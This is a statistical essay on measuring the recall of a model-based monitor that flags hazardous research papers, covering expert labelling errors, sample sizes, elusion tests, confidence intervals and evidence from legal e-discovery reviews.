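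Both readings imply that a monitor's recall will look higher than it is. Experts who review flagged papers will usually see the model's reasons for flagging them, but they will have no such explanations for unflagged papers. If the explanations wrongly persuade experts, the count of signals found will be too high. If the explanations help experts notice real hazards, experts will miss more of the signals in unflagged papers, where they don't have that help.

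### What small errors do to the count

The earlier arithmetic assumed that experts are always right. The table shows the results for the 100,000-document corpus if they instead recognise 88% of true signals and wrongly call 0.5% of harmless papers signals, rates most people would be happy with. Its figures scale up the sample of 1,500 to the whole unflagged pool.

| | True signals | Signals reported, on average |
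|---|---|---|
| Flagged pool (2,000) | 80 | 70 real + 10 spurious = 80 |
| Unflagged pool (98,000) | 20 | 18 real + 490 spurious = 508 |
| Recall | 80% | 14% |

Spurious signals cause almost all the damage. A sample of 1,500 unflagged papers will probably contain no true signal, since 20 among 98,000 papers averages 0.3 per sample. But experts will mark seven or eight harmless papers in it by mistake, which scales up to about 490 nonexistent missed signals, and the operator would conclude that a fairly good monitor was terrible.

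Signals that experts overlook distort the recall estimate less. If experts made no other mistakes, these would reduce the apparent misses from 20 to about 18, and estimated recall would stay the same as long as experts overlooked the same share in both pools. But experts would probably overlook a larger share in the unflagged pool, because the signals the monitor missed are likely to be harder to recognise. If experts recognised 88% of the signals in the flagged pool but only half of those in the unflagged pool, and made no other mistakes, they would report a recall of 88% instead of 80%.

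In principle, an operator who knows the error rates can undo their effect. Let $p$ be the true share of signals in the unflagged pool, $s$ the share of true signals that experts recognise and $f$ the share of harmless papers that they wrongly mark. The share they report, $q$, has two parts:

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

This correction is unreliable when signals are rare. Eight hits in 1,500 papers give a corrected estimate of 37 missed signals, which would make the monitor mediocre. If a single verdict changes and there are only seven hits, the estimate is minus 37, which is impossible.

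The operator would also have to know $f$ very precisely. If experts wrongly marked five of 1,000 papers known to be harmless, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%, which would produce roughly 160 to 1,140 spurious signals over 98,000 papers. Estimating that number to within 20 would take more than 450,000 test readings. Keeping spurious signals out of the count is far easier.

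### Getting better verdicts

The easiest remedy is to have a second reader check every hit. After reading 1,500 papers, the experts have only about eight to check again, and a 0.5% error rate matters much less on eight papers than on 98,000. If the second reader's mistakes were independent of the first's, only two or three of the 490 spurious signals would remain. They will not be fully independent, because a paper that confuses one reader is likely to confuse another. If the second reader repeated half of the first reader's mistakes, 245 would remain. The second reader therefore needs something the first did not have, such as access to the code, time to study the paper properly, or a requirement to write down how the harm would come about.

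However, rechecking only the papers that the first reader marked as signals can only reduce the number of misses, which suits the operator. It cannot find true signals that the first reader passed over. Finding those requires two people to read every paper in the sample, which takes 3,000 readings instead of 1,500. If each recognises 88% of signals independently, at least one of them will notice 98.6%. An adjudicator then settles the papers on which they differ, about 15 in this example.

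In *Whose Safety?*, human reviewers adjudicated 34 papers on which the two models disagreed about one label, and sided with the study's main model on 29. Reviewing only disagreements misses cases where both models made the same mistake. Pairing readers with different training, such as a virologist and a machine learning researcher, should make shared mistakes less common.

Adjudication is also better than a vote. Suppose a hazard is so subtle that each of three readers has a 30% chance of noticing it. A majority will notice it only 22% of the time, but at least one reader will notice it 66% of the time and can then explain it to the others. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* offers some support for this. Its reviewers rated the strength of published studies separately, with little agreement (an alpha of 0.16), and then discussed them.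 The final rating equalled the lowest that any reviewer had given in 78% of cases, and the paper concludes that discussion brings out problems that separate reading misses. This pattern could also mean that the harshest reviewer tends to win the argument.

To limit that risk, Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their views privately, then all share them before any discussion. Experts also should not see the model's verdict or reasoning before recording their own verdict. The operator should mix flagged and unflagged papers so that experts don't know which pool a paper came from. Experts who know they are reading unflagged papers may expect to find nothing and skim.

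Once these steps have removed nearly all the spurious hits, $f$ is close to zero and the correction formula becomes useful again, because it reduces to dividing by $s$. One confirmed signal in the sample of 1,500 represents about 65 missed signals, or about 74 if the experts recognise 88% of signals.

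## How can recall be estimated when most of the signals are unknown?

An operator can estimate recall by having experts read a random sample of the whole corpus and calculating the share of the signals in that sample that the monitor had flagged. This works without knowing the other signals because a random sample contains flagged and missed signals in roughly their true proportions. But when one document in 1,000 is a signal, experts have to read about 14,000 documents to support even the modest claim that recall is at least 80%.

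### Why impressions fail

Searchers' own estimates of how much they have found are unreliable, though asking for them would take far less work. Blair and Maron (1985) found in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* that lawyers in the train accident case believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents when they had found only 20% on average. The lawyers had every opportunity to search thoroughly. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information from a collection of just under 40,000 documents, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

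Blair and Maron estimated the actual recall for 40 of the requests, and it ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Most of the missed documents used different words from the searches. People who might have been to blame for an accident they were involved in called it an "event" or a "difficulty". One piece of equipment went by at least five names, and the evaluators spent more than 40 hours tracing these names through the documents before they ran out of time.

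Blair's (1996) retrospective on the experiment, *STAIRS Redux*, attributes the lawyers' confidence to what the researcher Don Swanson had earlier called the "fallacy of abundance". Almost any sensible search of a large collection finds something useful, and searchers take this as a sign that little is left to find. High precision may have added to the lawyers' confidence, but the evidence for that is weak. Precision averaged 85% when a lawyer was satisfied with the first set of results, compared with 79% overall, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

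Language models are much better than the keyword searches of 1985 at recognising a subject in unfamiliar words, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to the recall of a modern monitor. The overconfidence is more likely to recur, because people who review a monitor's output also see only what it flagged. It isn't limited to lawyers either. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

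Even the 20% recall estimate is probably too high. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, and Blair and Maron judged that a random sample would have to be unmanageably large, so they sampled the places where they expected to find missed documents. If a search had required four terms, for example, they looked among documents that contained three of the four. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they differed from ordinary search results. The estimates left out any relevant documents elsewhere, so each recall figure is a maximum.

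This method's estimate depends on how hard the auditor looks for missed documents. An auditor who makes little effort will find few and report high recall, which is the result people hope for. "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations," Blair remarks. Random sampling avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't choose which documents to check.

### Sampling the whole corpus

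The operator first fixes the corpus, including everything that the keyword filter rejected. Software then draws documents at random, giving each one the same chance of selection. Experts label the sample without knowing which documents the monitor had flagged. If they find $n$ signals and the monitor had flagged $k$ of them, the estimate is

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{k}{n}.$$

In the 100,000-document corpus with 100 signals, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten signals. If the monitor had flagged eight of them, its estimated recall would be 80%.

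The other 9,990 documents do not make this estimate any more precise. Oard and Webber explain that the sample size that matters for recall is the number of relevant documents in the sample, not the number that people read. The method therefore works well in some lawsuits but badly for rare signals. In Redgrave's comparison of legal reviews, a random sample of 1,000 documents included 73 that the expert marked as relevant. A sample of that size from the example corpus would contain about one signal, and with only one signal, the estimated recall would be either 0% or 100%.

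The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence shows how many signals a precise estimate needs. For a true recall of $R$ and a sample containing $n$ signals, the margin is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,R(1-R)}{m^2}.$$

The operator does not know $R$ in advance, so the cautious choice is to assume 0.5, which gives the largest $n$. For a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is 385. With Redgrave's 73 relevant documents, the margin for a search with 80% recall would be about nine points.

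Finding 385 signals by random sampling requires reading, on average, a number of documents equal to 385 divided by the prevalence. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate an average of 38,500 documents for a collection in which 1% are relevant, and they call this kind of sampling prohibitively expensive in many settings. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the average rises to 385,000, almost four times the size of the example corpus.

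That last number is too high, because the formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the corpus. A sample that covers most of the corpus has less sampling error. After the standard correction for this, the operator would need about 80 of the 100 signals, which means reading about 80,000 of the 100,000 documents. At the lawyers' speed of 20 documents an hour, this would take 4,000 hours of expert time. An operator who can spend that much time might as well read the remaining 20,000 documents and measure recall exactly.

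### Testing for a minimum

Showing that recall is above some minimum takes far fewer signals than measuring it to within five points. Suppose an operator wants to show that recall is at least 80%, and the monitor turns out to have flagged all 14 signals in a random sample. If its true recall were exactly 80%, each sampled signal would have an 80% chance of being one that it had flagged, and the chance of this happening 14 times in a row would be

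$$0.8^{14} \approx 0.044.$$

Any lower recall would make the chance smaller, so the operator can claim a recall of at least 80% using a method that is wrong less than 5% of the time. Thirteen signals would not be enough, because $0.8^{13}$ is about 0.055.

The same calculation works for other minimums. Showing a recall of at least 50% takes five signals, all flagged, and showing at least 90% takes 29, all flagged. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding that many signals would mean reading about 5,000 documents for the 50% minimum and 29,000 for the 90% minimum, compared with about 14,000 for the 80% minimum. At the lawyers' speed, reading 14,000 documents would take one person 700 hours, or about four months. An institution that cared about the answer could pay for that work.

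A sample of 14,000 documents may not be enough, because the number of signals in a random sample varies. Nearly half of all samples of that size from the example corpus would contain fewer than 14 signals. Experts would have to read about 20,000 documents to be 95% sure of finding at least 14. Alternatively, they can read documents in random order until they have found 14 signals. This does not bias the estimate of recall as long as the decision to stop depends only on the number of signals found, and not on whether the monitor had flagged them.

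The amount of reading depends on prevalence and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If a corpus of ten million documents also had a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 14,000 would still contain about 14 signals. An operator could therefore combine four quarterly corpora and read about 3,500 documents per quarter, but would get only one recall estimate a year, and that average could hide a bad quarter. The reading increases in proportion as signals become rarer, so at a prevalence of 0.01%, an operator would need to read about 140,000 documents to find 14 signals.

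Mistaken labels also matter more when the monitor fails for missing a single sampled signal. If experts mislabel 0.5% of harmless documents as signals, 14,000 documents will yield about 70 false signals and 14 real ones. The monitor will have left nearly all the false ones unflagged, and it will fail if a second expert confirms any of those.

### How good monitors fail

The test is unlikely to certify a bad monitor, but it often rejects a good one. If a monitor's true recall is 90%, the chance that it flagged all 14 signals is $0.9^{14}$, or about 23%, so it will fail more than three times out of four.

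With a larger sample, a monitor can miss a few signals and still pass. The first two columns below come from *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021), and each pair of numbers supports a claim of at least 80% recall at 95% confidence. The third column assumes a prevalence of 0.1%, and the last shows how often a monitor with 90% recall would pass if the corpus were much larger than the sample.

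| Signals in the sample | Flagged signals needed | Documents to read | Chance of passing with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 14,000 | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 22,000 | 34% |
| 30 | 28 | 30,000 | 41% |
| 50 | 45 | 50,000 | 62% |
| 106 | 92 | 106,000 | 89% |

A good monitor is likely to pass only if the sample is far larger than expert panels usually review. The sample size in the last row exceeds the number of documents in the example corpus.

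Reading more does not always help. With 29 signals, as with 22, the monitor can miss only one and still pass, so a monitor with 90% recall passes just 20% of the time. With 30 signals it can miss two, which doubles its chance of passing. An operator who reads until a fixed number of signals has turned up should therefore choose 22 or 30 rather than a number in between.

An operator whose monitor fails a test may be tempted to try again with a fresh sample. A monitor with 80% recall has a 4.4% chance of flagging all 14 signals in each test, and about a 30% chance of doing so at least once in eight quarterly tests. Lawyers do something similar when they sample the documents nobody has reviewed, resume searching if the result is poor, and then sample again. Lewis and colleagues point out that this process is more likely to end when a lucky sample makes the search look better than it is. A published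 pass is therefore weak evidence of high recall unless the operator also publishes the failures.

### Where the number 14 comes from

Lewis and colleagues studied a slightly different problem, when to stop reading. In the kind of legal review they examined, software ranks the documents, people read those at the top, and the software uses their verdicts to rank the rest again, until somebody decides that the reviewers have found enough. The obvious rule is to label a random sample beforehand, track what share of its relevant documents the reviewers have come across, and stop when that share reaches the target recall.

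That rule stops the review too early on average. Suppose the target is 50% recall and the sample contains ten relevant documents. The reviewers stop when they reach the fifth, but in a large collection they will by then have found only about 45% of all the relevant documents, on average. They check the estimate repeatedly and stop the first time it is high enough, so they tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too high.

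Lewis and colleagues avoid this by fixing the stopping point before the review begins. If the sample contains $n$ relevant documents, reviewers must come across $j$ of them, where $j$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{i=j}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.8^{i}\,0.2^{\,n-i} \le 0.05.$$

The left side is the chance of finding at least $j$ of the $n$ sampled documents if recall is 80%. With 14 sampled documents, only $j = 14$ brings this chance below 5%, and the sum reduces to $0.8^{14}$. With 13 or fewer, no value of $j$ does. The formula also works with values other than 80% and 5%. Grossman and Cormack had earlier proposed waiting until all of ten sampled documents were found to guarantee 70% recall. According to Lewis and colleagues, this is valid, but nine documents would be enough.

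The rule also applies to a monitor that gives every document a score. The operator can lower the threshold until the flagged pool contains all 14 sampled signals, instead of testing a fixed threshold. The monitor then cannot fail the test, but if one of the 14 signals has a very low score, the threshold has to fall that far and experts may have to read most of the corpus.

Lewis and colleagues' experiments on news stories show how much extra reading a small sample can cause. They simulated each review 100 times with different random samples. For one topic of medium frequency, the longest review with 14 relevant documents in the sample required 14 times as much reading as the longest with 30. The larger sample allowed the review to stop with two of those documents still unfound, so one or two unusual documents could not prolong it. But for a topic that made up only 0.24% of the stories, a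 sample of 14 required the least reading. Each relevant document in the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the software ranked the relevant stories so well that overshooting the target added little reading. Signals at 0.1% prevalence would take even more reading to sample, but a monitor may not rank them nearly as well.

The guarantee comes from probability theory and does not depend on the software, so it holds for a language model as it did for the simpler classifiers of 2021. It assumes that the sample is labeled correctly. Lewis and colleagues leave cases where experts disagree to future work.

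### A margin of error on prevalence is not one on recall

Lawyers often ask for a sample "with a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence", which requires about 2,400 documents. The margin applies to prevalence, and it is a share of all the documents, not of the relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain that the wording leads people to believe that such a sample will measure recall to within two points.

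In their earlier chapter, Grossman and Cormack illustrate the difference with a survey. About 2% of Canada's 38 million people, or 760,000, believe that the Earth is flat. A margin of two percentage points is also 760,000 people, so the nominal range is from zero to about 1.5 million flat-earthers. To estimate the number of flat-earthers to within 2% of that number, a survey would have to sample around half a million people.

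A sample of 2,400 documents from the example corpus contains 2.4 signals on average, and about one sample in 11 contains none. If experts find two signals in the sample and the monitor had flagged both, estimated recall is 100%, but true recall could be as low as 22%. The two-point margin of error is correct for prevalence but useless for estimating recall, because two percent of the corpus is 2,000 documents, 20 times the number of signals.

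It is easy to make the same mistake with the number 385. A sample containing 385 signals measures recall to within five points, but a sample of 385 documents measures only prevalence that precisely, and in the example corpus it would usually contain no signals.

Some searchers estimate recall by dividing the number of signals found by a total estimated from prevalence. Experts have read the flagged pool and found 80 signals. If a separate random sample of 2,400 documents contains two signals, the whole corpus should contain about 83, and recall should be 80 out of 83, or 96%. But with three signals in the sample the estimate is 64%, and with one it is 192%. Lewis and colleagues call this the countdown method and consider it seriously flawed, partly because it can produce a recall above 100%.

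In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack go further and argue that recall is the wrong way to judge a single search. Researchers devised recall to compare methods on the same documents with the same independent labels. Under those conditions, an expert who read every document would score only about 65% against a second expert's labels, because the two would disagree about what was relevant. Even an excellent search may therefore be unable to reach an absolute target of 80%. They recommend that lawyers choose a method that has already done well in careful trials, as doctors choose a drug.

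This is good advice for choosing a monitor, but it is less help to someone who already runs one, because nobody has published trials of monitors on hazardous AI research, and a method that works on company emails may not work on papers. The objection about disagreement is harder to answer, and it means that two monitors' recall figures are comparable only if the same experts applied the same definition. But Grossman and Cormack also concede that a sample of ordinary size can expose a major failure, though it cannot guarantee success. If experts read 10,000 documents and found that the monitor had flagged only two of the ten signals in them, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that recall was below 51%.

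### Intervals that claim too much

Operators who publish a range for recall can still get it wrong by using the standard formula. If the monitor had flagged eight of ten sampled signals, the formula gives 80% plus or minus 25 points, or 55% to 105%. If it had flagged all ten, the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count, puts the first range at 44% to 97%. Ten out of ten is consistent with a recall as low as 74%.

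Estimating recall is more complicated when auditors sample the flagged and unflagged pools separately, as they often do to reduce reading. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways of calculating a range for recall from such samples. He simulated thousands of searches with known recall, including a set designed to resemble those in large lawsuits, and counted how often each method's range contained the true value. In the lawsuit simulations, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time with the formula then in use, and 70% with a cruder formula from medical testing. On average, about 3% of the documents in these simulations were relevant, so signals at 0.1% would be a harder case.

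The error also appeared in a real evaluation. For one team in a 2009 legal search competition, the standard formula put recall between 49% and 107%, although the team was known to have missed some relevant documents. Webber's preferred method gave 45% to 93%.

Even the central estimate tends to be too high. In one of Webber's examples, a search has found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not retrieve, so its recall is 25%. An auditor who reads a random sample of 100 unretrieved documents should find about three relevant ones. Finding only one suggests 1,000 misses and a recall of about 50%, while finding five suggests 5,000 misses and a recall of about 17%. Finding two too few therefore raises the estimate by 25 points, but finding two too many lowers it by only eight. About one sample in 20 contains no relevant documents, which gives an estimate of 100%.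 The average estimate over all possible samples is 31%, compared with the true recall of 25%.

Webber recommends a method that does not assume symmetrical errors. It uses the sample from each pool to calculate the probability of every possible number of relevant documents in that pool. It then draws 40,000 pairs of numbers according to these probabilities, calculates the recall for each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In all three sets of simulations, these ranges contained the true recall about 95% of the time.

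This is an average over many searches, and the ranges do worse for some of them. Webber notes that anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum must use an exact method. His ranges are also wide, averaging 28 points in the lawsuit simulations, compared with 23 for the formula that was too often wrong. He argues that evaluators should still publish wide ranges, because nobody will try to reduce uncertainty they cannot see. An operator whose experts had read 10,000 documents and found ten signals, eight of them flagged, would then have to report that recall was at least 49%.

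## What does an elusion test prove?

An elusion test proves that the unflagged pool contains no more than a certain number of missed signals. Experts read a random sample of the documents the monitor did not flag, and the number of signals they find determines the limit. When signals are rare, the limit is usually too high to show good recall, even if the experts find none. The test also covers only the pool the sample came from, so it cannot detect signals that a human reader dismissed or an earlier filter removed.

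### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose experts read $n$ random unflagged documents and none of them is a signal. If a share $p$ of the pool consists of missed signals, each document has a $1-p$ chance of not being one, and the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

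Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly minus three.

In the 100,000-document corpus, 1,500 clean readings put the elusion rate below 0.2%. That seems excellent, but 0.2% of 98,000 documents is about 195 missed signals. Since the monitor found 80, the operator can claim only that recall is at least

$$\frac{80}{80 + 195} \approx 29\%.$$

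The table gives the result for other sample sizes. Its last column gives the chance of a clean sample if the monitor had 80% recall and so missed 20 signals.

| Clean readings | Missed signals still possible | Recall is at least | Chance of a clean sample with 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 585 | 12% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 195 | 29% | 73% |
| 2,399 | 122 | 40% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 58 | 58% | 35% |
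| 13,030 | 20 | 80% | 6% |

The sample size in the third row, 2,399, is the one lawyers customarily use for a two-point margin of error. Yang and colleagues call its popularity an "odd fixation".

To show 80% recall, the test must rule out more than 20 misses. The formula above would require about 14,700 clean readings, but it ignores that a sample this large uses up a good part of the pool. An exact calculation for sampling without replacement reduces the number to about 13,000.

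A monitor that misses 20 signals meets the recall target but has only a 6% chance of passing that test. A better monitor, one that found 90 of the 100 signals, would need about 12,000 clean readings to pass, and would get them about 27% of the time.

With 1,500 readings, finding no signals in the sample is weak evidence that the monitor works well, because a monitor that had found 80 signals and missed another 80 would still produce that result 29% of the time. If the experts find one signal among the 1,500, the number of signals the monitor could have missed rises to about 310, and the operator can claim a recall of only about 21%.

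### A low rate can be a bad result

A ceiling on the elusion rate itself, which some operators might prefer because it is easy to meet, can be too loose to show whether a monitor works. If the ceiling is 3%, for example, 99 clean readings are enough to show that the rate is below it. But 3% of 98,000 documents is 2,940, about 29 times the number of signals in the whole corpus. Signals are so rare that even a monitor that flagged nothing would pass the 99-document test about 91% of the time.

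An elusion rate is informative only in comparison with prevalence:

$$\text{recall} = 1 - \frac{\text{elusion rate} \times \text{unflagged share of the corpus}}{\text{prevalence}}.$$

In Redgrave's comparison of legal reviews, Keeling reports an elusion rate of 3% for the review by human readers using older software. About 7.3% of that collection was relevant, so a search that found nothing would have had an elusion rate of about 7.3%. The review's 3% elusion rate corresponded to a recall of 64%.

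Lilith Bat-Leah, who works on AI at the legal services company Epiq, shows that the same sample can lead to different conclusions about recall. Her two examples appear in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. In both, reviewers leave 100,000 documents unread, sample 383 of them and find five relevant ones. This implies that they missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. If the review had already found 30,000 relevant documents, its recall was between 91% and 99%. If it had found only 4,000, recall was between 57% and 91%.

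### Why clever sampling doesn't remove the cost

Experts read the flagged pool anyway, but their verdicts there cannot limit the number of misses, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two corpora can have identical flagged pools even if the first has no signals among its unflagged documents and the second has nothing but signals there. A calculation that uses only labels from the flagged pool must give the same answer for both. To be valid for the second corpus, it has to allow for 98,000 misses, which is every unflagged document and therefore a limit the operator knew before the experts read anything.

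Finding almost no signals in the lowest-scoring flagged documents therefore does not prove that documents with even lower scores contain fewer still. That inference may well be right, but it assumes that the model gives signals high scores, which is what an audit is supposed to test. If the model fails to recognise some kind of hazard, it will give papers containing that hazard scores far below the threshold.

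The second theorem concerns how many unflagged documents experts must read. Suppose an audit is meant to show that there are fewer than $m$ misses among $N$ unflagged documents. It may choose each document in light of the earlier verdicts and stop whenever it likes. Run it first on a pool with no signals, where it reads $T$ documents on average and always passes. Now hide $m$ signals at random in the pool. The chance that at least one of them is among the documents the audit reads is at most $mT/N$. If none is, the audit sees exactly what it saw before and passes again, this time wrongly. An audit that wrongly passes at most 5% of the time therefore needs

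$$\frac{mT}{N} \ge 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \ge 0.95\,\frac{N}{m}.$$

To show that the example monitor missed fewer than 21 signals, any such audit must read at least 4,430 documents on average. The simple random sample takes about 13,000. The theorem therefore does not rule out a method that reads up to two-thirds fewer documents, but it does rule out one that reads only a few hundred. Showing that the monitor missed nothing ($m = 1$) takes at least 93,100 readings, or 95% of the pool, and no such audit can do better than the simple random sample in that case.

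Because of the $N/m$ in this result, the effect of widening the search depends on how many signals the added documents contain. When the corpus grows tenfold, the amount of reading stays about the same if the number of signals also grows tenfold, but it grows about tenfold if the added documents are all harmless. Auditing sources that seldom contain signals therefore requires much more reading, but if an operator leaves them out, the audit provides no evidence about them.

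The theorem applies to audits that must be valid wherever the missed signals are. An auditor who assumes where they are likely to be can read less, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give exact lower limits for recall, which Webber had left to future work. If experts have read the whole flagged pool, the limit comes from the calculation that gave 29% above. If they have read only part of it, the total number of signals in that pool is uncertain too, and the operator has to divide the 5% chance of error between the two pools. Suppose experts read 500 of the 2,000 flagged documents and found 20 signals, then read 1,500 unflagged documents and found none. If the operator splits the error equally, the flagged pool could contain as few as 49 signals and the unflagged pool as many as 241. The guaranteed recall falls from 29% to about 17%, so reading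 the other 1,500 flagged documents would be well worth the effort.

These results assume that the operator finalized the monitor before seeing the audit labels, and that every label is correct. Lawsuits provide most of the evidence on what happens when labels are wrong.

### Signals that people read and dismissed

A software-assisted legal review usually ends with three piles of documents: those that reviewers accepted, those they read and rejected, and those nobody read. The usual elusion test samples only the third pile. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, part of the manual for a widely used review program, describes an "Elusion Only" option that samples documents that score below a chosen cutoff and have no reviewer verdict. This sample therefore cannot include a relevant document that a reviewer mistakenly rejected. The program also has an "Elusion with Recall" option,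 which samples from a wider set.

Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery consultant, shows how much this can matter with an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers have read one million of the five million documents in a collection. The table shows what a second look at random samples from each pile might find.

| | Accepted | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
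| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column. It takes all 250,000 accepted documents as relevant and adds 80,000 misses, giving a recall of

$$\frac{250{,}000}{250{,}000 + 80{,}000} \approx 76\%.$$

Sampling every pile shows that 25,000 of the accepted documents were not relevant and that reviewers had wrongly rejected 300,000 others. Recall is then

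$$\frac{225{,}000}{225{,}000 + 300{,}000 + 80{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

Nearly all the difference comes from the rejected pile, where Forrest assumes that 40% of the documents were relevant. Reviewers who made that many mistakes would be doing a terrible job. If only 4% of the rejected documents had been relevant, recall would be 67%, which is still lower than 76% but much less alarming. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when a court doubts the other side's search. His arithmetic shows that a large error is possible, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

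Filters that run before the language model cause the same problem if an operator samples only the documents the model rejected. An elusion test of a monitor should therefore sample from everything the monitor collected and did not flag, as the calculations above assume.

### The Irish comparison

The most detailed comparison of elusion tests with all-pool sampling comes from a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. Its administrators sued the former auditors for about $1 billion and had to search more than 300 million documents. They wanted to use software developed by Grossman and Cormack, but first had to show that it was as good as a leading commercial program, so they spent about €3 million on testing. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), experienced barristers reviewed the same documents with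 both programs. According to Forrest, this test used about 169,000 documents, and the commercial program was clearly Relativity's.

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, compares the elusion test that the commercial provider recommended with a "confusion test", which samples the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected as well as those that nobody had read. It gives results for six categories of document. Each elusion test was done twice, once by the pair of barristers who had carried out the review and once by a different pair.

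| Category | Recall by confusion test | Recall by elusion, same pair | Recall by elusion, different pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

Nine of the 12 elusion results are higher than the confusion result for the same category, one is equal and two are lower. On average, the elusion tests gave a recall about 12 percentage points higher. O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that the test produces "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates", and the inconsistency is at least as striking as the high estimates. Recall for category 9 was 91% or 40% depending on who read the sample, and for a tenth category, which had no confusion test, it was 89% or 15%.

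Harbison and colleagues attribute the high figures partly to incentives. Readers of an elusion sample know that each document they mark as relevant will lower the reported recall, so they may apply a stricter standard than they did in the review, perhaps without realising it. A vague definition makes this easier. The sixth category was ambiguous and had given the reviewers trouble throughout, so the readers could justify calling almost every document in the sample irrelevant. Its elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%.

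Grossman and Cormack were among the researchers, and the abstract reproduced in eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024) reports that their own program outperformed the commercial one on every measure. The two tests also differ in more than one respect, because the confusion test for each program counted relevant documents that the other program had found. Part of the gap may therefore come from misses that the other program exposed rather than from reviewers' mistakes. None of this explains why two pairs of barristers could get 89% and 15% from the same kind of test.

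Harbison and colleagues consider confusion tests, which sample every pool, much better than elusion tests but still flawed, because reviewers disagree about what is relevant. Two barristers who reviewed the first category agreed on 89% of the documents they both reviewed, but another pair with the same briefing agreed on only 56%. A companion paper, *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), argues that recall estimates are valid only if the people labelling the sample are independent of the search. It proposes mixing the validation documents into the ordinary review so that reviewers cannot tell which verdicts will count towards the test.

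### One review, 100% and 64%

Redgrave's 2026 study gives an even starker example. In one of its two reviews of 45,004 documents, a team of 24 spent 1,123 hours using Relativity's older software, which learns from reviewers' verdicts as they work. Their elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the standard calculation gave a recall of 100%. But the expert who read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection found that the review's recall was 64%.

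The review had found about 47 of the 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample (64%) and missed about 26. The working paper, in a passage that Forrest quotes, attributes the difference to reviewers marking relevant documents as irrelevant after reading them. This removed the documents from the search results without adding them to the pile that the elusion test sampled. The software also learned from the mistaken verdicts. Cameron concludes that the review missed more than a third of the relevant documents even though a long-established method, correctly used, had certified it as nearly perfect.

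Another possible cause is that members of the team also judged the elusion sample and missed relevant documents there for the same reasons they missed them in the review. The 100% would then be too high even for the unread pile.

Redgrave's other review used Relativity's generative AI product, aiR for Review, and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. Its recall was 88%, or about 64 of the 73 relevant documents. The difference between the AI and the human team is too large to be chance, even though the samples are small. The exact 95% confidence interval is roughly 78% to 94% for the AI and 52% to 75% for the team. The AI's recall is also higher if the ten documents the expert changed their mind about are counted as relevant. It is then 89%, and the team's is between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the team found.

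The comparison still favours the AI in two ways. First, the AI's precision was 29% and the team's was 39%, which implies that the AI flagged about 220 of the 1,000 sampled documents while the team accepted about 120. The team would also have found more of the relevant documents if it had accepted more borderline ones. Second, the team's 64% recall already reflects human readers' mistakes, while the AI's 88% is its recall before anyone has checked the documents it flagged. If people then read those documents and recognised 88% of the relevant ones, which was the best result for Redgrave's expert, the final recall would be about 77%.

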